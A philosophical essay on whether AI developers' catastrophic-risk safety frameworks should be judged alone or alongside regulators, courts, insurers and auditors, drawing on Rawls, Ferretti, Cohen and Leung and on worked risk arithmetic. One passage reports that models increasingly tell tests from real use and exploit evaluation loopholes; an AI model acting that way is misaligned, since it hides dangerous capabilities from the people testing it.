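# Whether AI developers' safety commitments should be judged alone or as part of a wider system of institutions

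## What the two positions claim

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for identifying, judging and reducing catastrophic risks from its AI systems. Companies began publishing these documents in 2023, mostly without being legally required to, and legislators have since begun to build on them. Suppose a developer runs every test its framework prescribes, puts every safeguard in place, and holds back a release when the framework requires it. But it works in a country with no AI regulator, no outside auditor and no insurance against the harm its systems might do. Has the developer done what morality requires?

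People who agree on every fact of this case can still reach different answers because they disagree about what the moral demands on AI safety apply to. A moral demand here means a condition for imposing a risk on other people permissibly or justly, whether or not any law states it. One view applies these demands to each developer directly, while another applies them to the regime, meaning the combined set of developers, regulators, courts, insurers and auditors, including any gaps. The case is simplified but fairly close to present conditions. In *United States*, a survey of American rules from the law firm Baker McKenzie, Tam described a federal government that largely favours voluntary, industry-led safeguards, with binding duties coming from a few states such as California.

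### What a safety framework contains

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, divided the typical framework into four parts. First, the developer describes how its systems could lead to a catastrophe and sets thresholds, usually levels of capability, at which the danger requires new measures. Second, it specifies evaluations, which are tests meant to show whether a model has reached a threshold. Third, it lists the safeguards required at each level and the point at which work must pause. Fourth, it states who makes decisions and who oversees compliance. They defined a catastrophe as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a cutoff they called somewhat arbitrary.

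The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how the parts connect. It is excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that helped to invent such policies. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI undertakes not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could for instance enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. As Alaga and colleagues observed, there is no universal standard for how much remaining risk is acceptable, so each developer decides for itself.

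METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. By then, twenty companies had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that sixteen of them made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. More companies may have published one since, because California now requires large developers to do so.

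All twelve documents contain safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a test can miss a real danger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at five of the largest developers, but also gaps in numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

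Keeping a safety framework "to the letter" may require little if its wording is loose or the developer can change it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. A company that considers a pause and decides against it has kept that kind of promise. Companies also revise their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Revision is sensible in a field that moves this fast, but Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments in the frameworks they compared seemed to have weakened without a clear justification. The opening case should therefore specify that the framework is demanding and that the developer does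 not loosen it when it becomes inconvenient, since the moral question remains even then.

### Three positions

The holist position is that moral demands about AI safety apply to the whole set of institutions, so one can judge a developer's safety framework only together with the other institutions. The disaggregated position is that these demands apply to each developer directly, whatever the other institutions do. The mixed position is that some demands apply to each developer directly and others apply only to the whole set.

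In the opening case, a holist will not clear or condemn the developer on its framework alone, because the framework is only one part of the country's arrangements for AI risk, and those arrangements have large gaps. A defender of the disaggregated position judges the developer's own conduct against the demands. On this view, the lack of a regulator is unfortunate for the country, but it neither excuses the developer nor puts it at fault. A defender of the mixed position reaches a split verdict, since the developer may have kept the danger small, as it should, and still operate in a regime that fails people in other ways.

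The labels "holist" and "disaggregated" describe views that people hold under other names or hold only in part. Writers on AI safety don't seem to use these labels for this dispute, though "holism" appears in the literature with other meanings. *AI Safety* (2024) uses it for replies that weigh an early AI failure by its effect on everything that follows, including the lessons learned. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) uses it for the idea that understanding how an AI system behaves requires considering data, algorithms and infrastructure together.

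Lechterman's *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, a work of political theory, comes closest to stating the dispute directly. Lechterman contrasted two views of where principles of political morality apply. Some writers want the principles to apply directly to AI models or to the people who build and run them, so that, for example, a model must itself promote equality or its training must incorporate the public's opinions. An older tradition applies the principles first to a society's basic structure, and to firms only through the rules that structure imposes on them. On this view, a company that decides such questions itself may even be guilty of an "illegitimate privatization of public responsibilities". Lechterman treated the choice between the two views as unresolved.

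The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "basic structure" for a society's main institutions taken together, and held that principles of justice apply first to them. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) quotes his 1971 definition, which concerns how these institutions "distribute fundamental rights and duties" and divide the gains from cooperation. They include the constitution, the legal system and the organisation of the economy. Rawls's principles for them are usually summarised as equal basic liberties for everyone and the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. A single firm that obeys fair laws does not have to run its business by the difference principle, since the tax system and property rules implement it. Critics objected early on that the approach overlooks the wrongs that individuals do. Rawls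 also called his account an "ideal theory", and the paper infers that it does not suit the regulation of present conditions. That worry has some force in the opening case, where the institutions that would put the principles into effect do not exist.

Extending this contrast to catastrophic risk takes a further step, because Lechterman's examples concern equality and democratic say. A demand not to expose strangers to grave danger looks more like the ordinary duty of a driver or a builder, and nobody thinks a driver may ignore that duty until the state sets speed limits. Holists therefore have to explain why this demand should wait for institutions. Defenders of the disaggregated position have to explain how one firm could satisfy a demand about who gets to decide.

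Engineers have a view similar to holism. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies the lessons of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI, recommends looking for hazards in the whole system, including its people and organisations, because developers typically do not control all the conditions that lead to an accident. *AI safety is not a model property* disputes the assumption that safety lies in the model, and Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Safe Models* argues for shifting attention from safe models to safe "ecosystems", meaning the settings in which people use them. These claims about what produces safety support holism but do not settle the question, because each organisation can have its own obligations even when several contributed to an accident.

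*Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog about harms such as bias and chatbot misinformation, is closer to the disaggregated side. It argues that the retreat of federal regulation shifts the burden of responsibility "more squarely" onto the businesses that deploy AI. This fits the disaggregated position only partly, because if the burden grows when regulators leave, then what a company owes depends partly on what other institutions do. A strict defender of the position would say that the company owed it all along.

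Several policy proposals divide the work between developers and public bodies, which suits the mixed position. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that states set how much of each kind of impact is tolerable and that developers demonstrate their models stay within those limits. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law on frontier AI lets companies design their own risk practices and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Companies have a much larger part in deciding what counts as safe enough under the California law than under the first proposal.

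### Three questions that run together

Arguments about safety frameworks often mix up three questions, namely what a demand applies to, who has the duty to act on it, and what a framework can achieve by itself. Answering one does not answer the other two.

A holist can say, for example, that the demand to compensate the injured applies to the regime. An injured person must be able to collect the money from someone, but it makes no moral difference whether the developer, an insurer or a public fund pays. A developer that pays a victim nothing directly does not violate the demand, so long as the fund pays. But the fund needs contributions, and the court that decides a claim needs the developer's records, so each developer has duties to contribute and to keep records. Where there is no fund, it may have a duty to help set one up. A holist about what a demand applies to can therefore derive duties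 for individual companies from a demand on the whole. Rawls similarly held that individuals have a duty to support just institutions, and to help bring about missing ones where this is not too great a burden on them.

Who should act is often a practical question of who has the knowledge and resources. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares fixed rules with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Under fixed rules, the regulator has to work out which practices are adequate, although it tends to know less than the companies do. With safety cases, the developer specifies the practices and the regulator reviews the argument. One drawback is that regulators may come to rely on industry for information and build up less expertise of their own. This comparison is about assigning tasks efficiently, so both holists and people who reject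 holism could accept it.

How much a framework can achieve alone is largely an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. Alaga and colleagues divide it into whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company adhered to it, whether the company will adhere to it, and whether third parties can assure themselves of both. The opening case assumes that the company adheres and removes the third parties, so only the first question remains, and nobody can answer it with confidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, reported that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. It also reported that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could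 go undetected. A framework that triggers safeguards when a test result crosses a threshold has this weakness even if the company follows it faithfully. In a foreword to the same report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called global risk management frameworks "still immature", with limited numerical benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence.

Stelling and colleagues' scores support the same conclusion, though they measure something narrower. The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The scores reflect whether a commitment appears in the document, not how well it works or whether the company does more than it has written down. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company's systems are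 dangerous, but much better evidence that an outsider could not tell from the framework alone whether they are.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) considers how many parties each safety measure needs. A laboratory can publish tomorrow, without anyone's consent, who in the company has the power to stop a system. It needs a contract to give an outsider that power, and only a law can make such arrangements last. On this account, a careful developer in a country without institutions can still do a fair amount, but it cannot supply a check that it has no power to undo.

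### The four tests

Four tests apply the moral demands to a developer or a regime: whether the risk is low enough, whether someone with the authority to set the limit did so, whether outsiders check compliance, and whether the injured receive compensation. The last three involve other parties, so the wording may seem to favour the holist. But a defender of the disaggregated position can restate the tests as duties of the company, which must seek authority for its limit, admit inspectors and set money aside for compensation. Part of the dispute is whether these duties capture everything the original tests require.

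The size of the risk matters morally because people have a claim not to bear a serious chance of grave harm for the sake of someone else's project, even if nothing goes wrong. Other industries put figures on acceptable risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but don't specify how likely a disaster is. When the possible harm is extreme, even a small chance of it can seem too high. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, considered the early worry that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, and thought that a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would likely have been too high. The size of the risk also depends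 on whose risk one counts, since five developers that each keep within an acceptable limit may together exceed it.

It matters who set the limit because people who have no say in a danger they must live with are under the power of those who chose it, even when the choice is a good one. Republican political theory calls this domination. Douglas (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, combined this idea with a distinction between those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. One person can have all three roles, as a mountaineer does. A developer that picks its own threshold makes the decision and expects to profit, while most of the people exposed had no part in the decision.

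Outside checks are a separate demand because people at risk cannot reasonably rely on a promise if only the party that gains by breaking it can verify it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared the situation to football, where players do not call their own fouls. They wrote that at most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

Corrective justice requires someone to compensate for losses caused by wrongful conduct. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) traces this idea to Aristotle and applies it to damage from automated decisions. The Blog of the APA essay, drawing on the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, counts fair compensation among the duties that remain even after an outcome nobody could have anticipated. But money does nothing for the dead, and a single company may be unable to pay $100 billion, the threshold Alaga and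 colleagues use for a catastrophe.

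## Thomas Ferretti's argument that regulation comes before self-regulation

Ferretti (2022), in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, argued that where adequate AI regulation does not yet exist, a company's ethical priority should be to help governments build it, ahead of regulating itself. On this view, the careful developer in the opening case, which keeps a demanding framework in a country with no AI regulator, may have neglected its main duty. The argument concerns AI ethics in general, and its examples are content moderation, privacy and the economic effects of automation. Its premises do not all apply equally well to catastrophic risk.

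### The division of moral labour

The argument draws on an idea in liberal political philosophy called the division of moral labour. People in a free society disagree about religion, what makes a life go well and much of what they owe each other. Rawls concluded that the principles that govern their shared institutions can differ from those that guide their personal lives. Public institutions are responsible for justice, while private people and businesses support those institutions and follow their rules, for instance by voting, paying taxes and stopping at red lights. Beyond that, they are free to pursue their own aims. Samuel Scheffler, in a 2005 symposium with Véronique Munoz-Dardé, called the division a "strategy for accommodating diverse values".

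This freedom depends on working institutions. In a passage Ferretti quotes in *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, his Justice Everywhere summary of the paper, Rawls wrote that people can lead their lives "secure in the knowledge" that other parts of the social system are correcting injustices. A company in a country with no AI regulator lacks that knowledge. The division of labour therefore covers what the company should do once institutions work, but what it should do before then needs a further argument.

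Lechterman doubts that the idea can survive AI unchanged, since philosophers developed it long before AI became common. The traditional view leaves technology outside the basic structure. The counterargument is that AI now affects so much of economic and political life that theorists must count it as part of the structure to be able to respond to the claims of justice it raises. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, also call it an open question how far AI belongs to the structure of society. Rawls put the basic structure first because it affects people's lives so profoundly, and a company whose products could endanger a whole population has profound effects too. If its models belonged to the structure, the company would be more like a court or a central bank than an ordinary firm, and it could not leave justice to others.

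### From three premises to a ranking of duties

In steps, Ferretti's argument runs as follows:

1. Legitimate democratic processes should validate the principles of AI ethics.
2. Compliance with those principles should be stable.
3. Putting them into practice should be as efficient as possible.
4. In many cases, binding government regulation is in principle the best way to achieve all of this.
5. Firms should therefore obey adequate regulation where it exists. Where it does not, their priority should be to help governments build it.

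Content moderation offers the clearest case for the democratic premise. Facebook uses neural networks to help decide whether each post is terrorist propaganda, fake news, harassment or hate speech. People disagree about what belongs in these categories, and a platform of that size can undermine free speech by removing too much. In a Justice Everywhere post, Ferretti tentatively concludes that the principles of moderation should come from a legitimate decision procedure. Governments can hold a vote and are better able to secure publicity and accountability. Lechterman observes that proposals for governing AI tend to use the same words, such as "fairness" and "accountability", but differ over what the words mean and which matters more. Somebody has to settle those differences, and a company has no special standing to do it for everyone.

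Regulation is more stable than a voluntary promise because governments can enforce it. A government can compel a company to protect its users' privacy, whereas a company that has only promised to do so can change its mind. Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025), in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, support this by noting that the many voluntary codes companies and other bodies have adopted seem to have done little to improve practice inside AI organisations. They argue that binding law gives organisations a motive to comply and helps settle what vague principles mean. Law would therefore help clarify the loosely worded promises in safety frameworks. Maclure and Morin-Martel still see a role for a company's internal rules. They think the design of its decision-making matters more than the personal ethics of its staff, provided that law backs it.

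The efficiency premise relies on the government's ability to gather information in one place and coordinate many actors. Ferretti applies it mainly to the distributive effects of AI, such as who loses work to automation and who gains. If companies each addressed these effects alone, they could easily duplicate some efforts and leave some people without help. Ferretti writes that relying on such inferior means would "delay justice at best and sustain injustice at worst".

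Ferretti qualifies the fourth step by saying that governments are the best instruments "in principle (if not yet in practice)". The premises describe what a capable and legitimate government could do. Where governments are unfair, absent or ineffective, he accepts that companies must take on more responsibility. Their first-best strategy is to improve the institutions by supporting the rapid adoption of binding law, giving lawmakers the information they need and helping to make governments more legitimate. Self-regulation is second-best, and the Justice Everywhere post says it becomes permissible only when the first-best strategy is impossible.

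Taken strictly, this would forbid a company that is able to support legislation from regulating itself. That is hard to believe, and hard to reconcile with Ferretti's remark that businesses "seem to have no choice but to self-regulate" until the law catches up. A bill can take years to pass, and in the meantime the company's engineers have to release products under some rule. A looser and more plausible reading is that a company may do both but should give priority to supporting legislation when the two compete for money, staff or political effort. This makes the conclusion more modest, since few companies have to choose between writing a safety framework and supporting a bill.

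### The charge that self-regulation privatises a public decision

The harshest criticism of self-regulation, which Lechterman reports from the traditional view, is that it privatises public responsibilities. For example, a company might poll its users about the values its model should have and train the model on the results. The company would choose whom to ask, how to phrase the questions and what to do with the answers. Even if it meant well, it would be running a democratic process without having been elected to do so.

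A safety framework is open to a similar complaint, because a company that publishes a risk threshold has decided how much danger other people should live with. But abandoning the framework would not hand that decision back to the public, since a developer that releases a powerful model without any threshold also accepts an unstated level of risk on everyone's behalf. The complaint is therefore a reason for someone else to set the limit, but not for the company to stop limiting itself in the meantime. It is a much stronger objection to a company that cites its own framework to argue against legislation.

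Content moderation also differs from catastrophic risk in what happens when a company is too strict. If Facebook removes too much, it silences people. If a developer holds back a model that the public would have accepted, people can lose real benefits, but the company has exposed nobody to danger. A developer therefore needs less of a mandate to be cautious than to take risks.

### Cohen and Murphy against separate principles

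Ferretti's argument rests on the idea that institutions and persons need different principles. Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, calls this idea dualism and names G. A. Cohen and Liam Murphy as its main "monist" critics, who hold that the same basic principles apply to both.

Cohen's best-known argument concerns pay. Suppose a surgeon is willing to work full time for $150,000 a year, but threatens to halve her hours unless she gets $400,000. Poor patients are better off if the hospital pays, so the difference principle appears to allow the higher salary. Cohen replied that the inequality is necessary only because the surgeon makes it necessary, and that she could not make such a demand if she accepted the principle herself. Murphy (2012), in a reprint of *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, says the argument was meant to show that Rawls's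 account, properly interpreted, allows far less inequality than Rawls thought.

Similarly, suppose an AI developer tells legislators that it will move its research abroad if they pass a strict safety law. They pass a weak law instead, because a strict one may protect people less if the company leaves. Given the threat, the weak law might be the best available, and the developer obeys it fully. Someone who asks only whether the company obeys the best available law will find nothing wrong. Ferretti can object to the threat because he gives companies a duty to support adequate regulation, but then he too judges them by more than their obedience to the law.

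Murphy (1998) makes the more general case in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*. He accepts that leaving most of the work of justice to institutions is practical, since it keeps the burden on individuals low, but he denies that this shows that institutions and individuals have separate basic principles. Hibbert's *Responsibility in Theories of Social Justice* describes the corresponding view, that the demands of justice are present "with or without institutions". Applied to the opening case, this view comes close to the disaggregated position, though the lack of a regulator may still change what the developer can usefully do.

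Much of Ferretti's argument still holds despite this criticism. A monist can accept that stability and efficiency are practical reasons to prefer law to promises, but has no reason to rank law first in every case. If legislation is ten years away and a company could prevent most of the harm now by changing its own conduct, that change should come first. Onora O'Neill, whom Ferretti also lists among the critics, has similarly argued that companies and other bodies may have to take on tasks of justice when states are weak or unjust.

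*Institutions and Social Justice* defends Rawls, arguing that Cohen and Murphy misunderstand how the principles for institutions and those for individuals work in a view like his. Rawls held that individuals have "natural duties", including a duty not to harm or injure others, whatever institutions they live under. So even Rawls, the leading defender of separate principles, would not say that a developer may freely endanger people until regulation is in place. Cohen and Rawls disagreed about equality, and in particular about whether people must apply a principle of distribution in their own economic choices. The two sides are much closer on the duty not to harm, so their dispute matters less for catastrophic risk than it first appears.

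### Whether a regime can have duties

Another objection applies to holism generally. A regime cannot deliberate or act, so it is hard to see how it could have a duty. The philosopher Stephanie Collins holds that only a group with its own procedure for making decisions, such as a company or a state, can have duties. In a looser group, the duties belong to the members, and may include a duty to respond to what the others do so that together they bring about the right result. If Collins is right, a holist who says that the regime ought to compensate victims has not identified anyone who has that duty.

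The best reply is that judging an arrangement is different from assigning a duty. Himmelreich and Lim illustrate this with an example from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her flat because a property company has bought the building. She cannot afford to live near her work, so she spends her savings on a car and finds a place 45 minutes away. The new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children may become homeless. Everyone she dealt with may have been decent and acted within the law. Young still called Sandy's situation unjust, and located the injustice in the structure, meaning the combination of rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that left her with so few options. One can accept this without thinking that the housing market is an agent. Himmelreich and Lim add that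 even people and organisations not to blame for a structural injustice have some responsibility to address it in future.

Their main AI example shows why it can be right to examine the structure. American hospitals used an algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra care, and it selected Black patients less often than equally ill white patients. It predicted medical costs accurately for both groups, so testing only that accuracy would have revealed no bias. But its designers had treated cost as a measure of need, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

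This reply saves holism but weakens it. If the regime can be judged but can't have duties, then every duty falls on one of its members, which seems to return the holist to the disaggregated position's starting point. The two positions still differ in how they work out those duties, because a holist derives them from what the regime lacks. In a country without a regulator, a developer's duties would then include helping to create one, which is also Ferretti's conclusion.

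Sandy's case is a poor model for some of what AI developers do. No one person put her in danger, whereas a company that releases a model it has reason to think is dangerous acts knowingly and is identifiable. Structural criticism fits best where many individually acceptable acts add up to a bad result, so a reckless company should not escape blame by pointing to the structure.

### Leung's case for company leadership

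Ferretti assumes that governments are, at least in principle, better placed than companies to govern AI. In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung, a researcher on AI governance, argued that companies are better placed in the early stages. She said that laws are written as if a technology will stay the same, and that it has already changed by the time they pass. She argued that states also lack the expertise to understand where AI is heading, so they either restrict it too much out of fear or do too little, too late. The leading companies, in her view, have that expertise, see new results as they happen and already operate across borders.

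Leung argued that profit can push companies towards the public good even if they are not kind, because a company that ignores the problem risks costly regulation, lost customers and staff who quit. She cited two precedents. Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening their customers' requests for dangerous uses, and a couple of years after most American firms were doing so, screening became government policy. Private firms also developed the early encryption products that became American standards. She added that a company needs functioning markets and a stable society, so it has reason to avoid a disaster.

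The DNA case is a problem for Ferretti's ranking of law above self-regulation. Companies were screening before the policy was introduced, and this seems to have prepared the way for it, so the two were not competing. Safety frameworks have also moved from voluntary practice towards law. For a company that wants good regulation, trying out a rule on itself may be one of the more useful ways to help.

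Leung's argument about incentives is weaker. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* points to OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit that claimed not to need a financial return, and just over three years later adopted a "capped-profit" model to attract money for computing power and staff. Leung herself granted that some companies don't care much about safety and ethics and can get away with it. Her remark about costly regulation also points to a danger in Ferretti's proposal. By "poor" regulation she meant regulation that is costly for firms, but the law that best protects the public may well be costly for them, so a company that offers to help lawmakers has an interest in steering them away from such a law. The duty Ferretti proposes must therefore be to help build adequate regulation, including regulation the company would rather not have.

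Just Security reports that most states are more afraid of regulating AI too much than too little. Governments also lack expertise, but they can partly remedy this. A critic who replied to Leung's talk online argued that regulation can work much as safety cases do, with each company showing that it has taken suitable precautions, instead of relying on rigid rules. Under another proposal, governments would set the goals and require companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete to find better methods. Both arrangements use private expertise without giving companies the final say. Some governments have also hired technical experts since 2018, for instance at Britain's AI Security Institute.

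On legitimacy, Leung suggested that one might accept less democracy in exchange for speed and better design. Another commenter went further and denied that states have any special authority, since a government may be justified simply by passing good laws. If so, a company with good rules could claim some authority too. But even good rules need correcting when they turn out to be wrong, and voters can at least remove a government. Asked what people could do if the companies did not act as hoped, Leung said she had not worked out an answer. She also never claimed that companies would be enough on their own, since they cannot pass laws and often need outside groups to monitor them. Given these concessions, she and Ferretti disagree mostly about who should act first.

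### From AI ethics to catastrophic risk

Acting first matters more when the harm is irreversible. A government that takes five years to tax the profits of automation can still repay some of what people lost in the meantime, but it can't do the same for people who have died. Ferretti's warning that inferior private measures "delay justice" assumes that better public measures would otherwise come sooner, and there is no sign of them in the opening case.

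Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's systems carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year until a law removes the danger. The law will arrive in three years, or in two if the developer campaigns for it. Campaigning without any safeguards leaves a total chance of about 2 in 1,000. Strong safeguards that cut the yearly chance to 1 in 5,000 leave about 0.6 in 1,000 without campaigning and 0.4 with it. Weak safeguards that cut the risk by only a tenth leave 2.7 in 1,000 without campaigning, so campaigning alone does more good than they do. If there are also three equally dangerous competitors that take no precautions, campaigning alone leaves about 8 in 1,000 and the strong safeguards alone about 9.6, because the law covers every company and the safeguards cover only one. Doing both leaves the lowest risk in every case.

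These sums treat the danger a company creates and the danger its rivals create as interchangeable, which is morally doubtful. A factory owner who campaigns for a ban on dumping poison in a river must not keep dumping until the ban passes, even if the ban will save more lives than one factory's stopping would. Likewise, lobbying does not fulfil a company's duty to keep its own risk low. Ferretti's ranking should therefore give way on the first of the four tests. Whether the developer must do more because others do too little is a separate question.

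The democratic premise carries over better, though in a narrower form. Hardly anyone thinks mass death is acceptable, so there is less need to vote on the aim of preventing it than there is with hate speech. But people disagree about how much risk of disaster to accept for benefits such as faster medical research or economic growth. The company has to set a limit before the law does, but it can publish the limit, explain its reasoning and treat the limit as provisional. The company should accept a stricter limit if a legislature later sets one, but Ferretti's argument doesn't oblige it to take more risk if the legal limit is looser.

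The case for outside enforcement is stronger for catastrophic risk than for most of AI ethics. A company that follows its moderation policy nine times out of ten may do a lot of good, but the same rate of compliance with a rule against releasing a catastrophically dangerous model could be fatal. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that every major approach now in use ties governance to the entity being governed, and that such arrangements cannot cope with the full range of threats, from contained harms to autonomous action by AI systems. If that is correct, passing a law is not enough either, because a regulator that depends on what companies choose to tell it would seem to have the same defect. Leung was right that companies know their own systems best, but each sees mainly its own, and only a government can require all of them to share what they know.

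None of Ferretti's premises deals directly with compensation, the last of the four tests. The argument about stability extends to it fairly naturally, because a court can order a company to pay, while a company that has only promised to compensate victims can later refuse. Even without a statute or a court order, a developer could place money in a trust that it has no power to empty.

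## Five developers that each keep within an acceptable limit

How low a company must keep its own risk may depend on how many other companies there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each run a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The risks are independent, meaning that a failure at one developer doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. Each developer follows its own safety framework, which treats a 1% risk as acceptable.

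Each developer has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe. The chance that all five do is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, or about 95.1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

Over ten years, the combined risk rises to 39.5%, compared with 9.6% for one developer alone. Each developer has kept within its limit, yet people face almost five times the annual risk that any of them considered acceptable.

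The 1% figure is far higher than regulators accept elsewhere. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A lower limit wouldn't remove the problem, because if each developer's risk is small and independent, five developers at the limit still create about five times the risk of one.

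Risks also accumulate when companies release one model after another. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discussed what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2% for continued AI development as a whole. Häggström warned against applying such a figure to each release, since GPT-5, GPT-6 and every new version of Claude or Gemini would then be allowed its own 2% risk. If each release carried that risk, extinction would be more likely than survival by the thirty-fifth.

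### Who may divide a joint limit

If 1% is instead the limit for all five developers together, each can run a risk of about 0.2%, since 1 − 0.998⁵ is just under 1%. Somebody has to divide this joint risk budget among the developers.

According to Koessler and colleagues, the American space industry, for example, used to have a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure). A single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three later replaced them, which simplified licensing and left the total permitted risk almost unchanged. This change was easy because one licensing process covered the whole launch.

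Nobody has that kind of authority over the five developers, and none of them can keep the total risk within the budget alone. If one cuts its risk to 0.2% while the others stay at 1%, the total falls only from 4.9% to 4.1%. If it closes down, the total is still 3.9%.

Dividing the budget also determines who profits from a risk that everyone bears. Equal shares would let a small laboratory impose as much risk as a large one. Shares based on expected benefits would require someone to compare the value of a medical advance with that of a better coding tool. An auction would favour the richest company, and shares based on past risk-taking would reward whoever had taken the largest risks. The five could negotiate a division themselves, but they would be deciding how much risk other people must live with, and a sixth developer would have no reason to respect the deal.

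A sixth developer with a risk of 0.2% would push the total to 1.2%. To get back to 1%, all six would have to cut their risk to about 0.17% each. A framework that was strict enough last year would then be too lax, even though its company had changed nothing. A holist would explain this by saying that one can't tell from a framework alone whether its limit is low enough.

A defender of the disaggregated position can answer that ordinary duties also depend on circumstances. A driver must slow down in heavy traffic, but the duty is still the driver's. A cautious developer could keep its risk to 0.1%, leaving room for ten companies. I think this reply is right about who has the duty, but a developer, unlike a driver who can see the traffic, doesn't know how much risk its rivals are running, and someone still has to choose the total limit of 1%.

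Some industries set a separate limit for each source of danger. British nuclear limits, for instance, apply to each plant and don't cap the national total. This is easier to accept when the harm is mostly local. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles, and few people live near many plants. For AI, Koessler and colleagues thought the area considered might have to be unrestricted, because companies offer their services worldwide. All five developers therefore expose the same people to risk, and each person's total risk is the sum of the five.

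### Correlated risks

The total risk also depends on whether the developers fail for the same reasons. Suppose all five rely on the same faulty safety test, and the fault causes a catastrophe either at every company or at none. Each company's risk is still 1%, and so is the chance of at least one catastrophe. If half of each company's risk comes from the shared fault and the rest is independent, the total is about 3%.

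The lower total is less reassuring than it looks, because when the shared fault does cause a disaster, all five systems fail at once. That probably does more damage and leaves fewer sound systems to help with the response.

Correlation has the opposite effect on safeguards when disaster requires all of them to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in a factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the valves failed independently, all three would fail once in a billion cases, but a single fire could destroy them all. Likewise, an outside auditor who repeats the developer's tests adds less protection than one who uses different tests. Anyone managing a joint limit therefore has to know what the developers and their checkers have in common, which no developer can learn by examining only itself.

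### How all five can call their contribution small

Companies can also measure marginal risk, the risk that one system adds to what already exists. This can hide a large total risk. Suppose a criminal wants dangerous technical help, and each of five AI systems has an independent 50% chance of supplying it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. With four systems, it is 93.8%. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its system adds just 3.1 percentage points to the risk from the other four.

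If each company's framework allows an increase of up to five points, all five companies pass. Their reported contributions add up to 15.6 points, so about 81 of the 96.9 points appear in no company's count. Withdrawing any one system would reduce the danger only a little, even though withdrawing all five would remove it entirely.

How much each system adds also depends on the order of release. The first system adds 50 points, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on down to 3.1 for the fifth. A developer that waits for its rivals therefore appears more responsible, even though its system is just as dangerous as theirs. Once all five are available, the first developer can redo the calculation and conclude that its system now makes hardly any difference.

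These effects are weaker when the risks are small. In the original example, each developer runs a 1% risk and adds 0.96 percentage points to the total from the other four, nearly all of its own risk. Marginal figures mislead most when someone else would probably supply the same help anyway.

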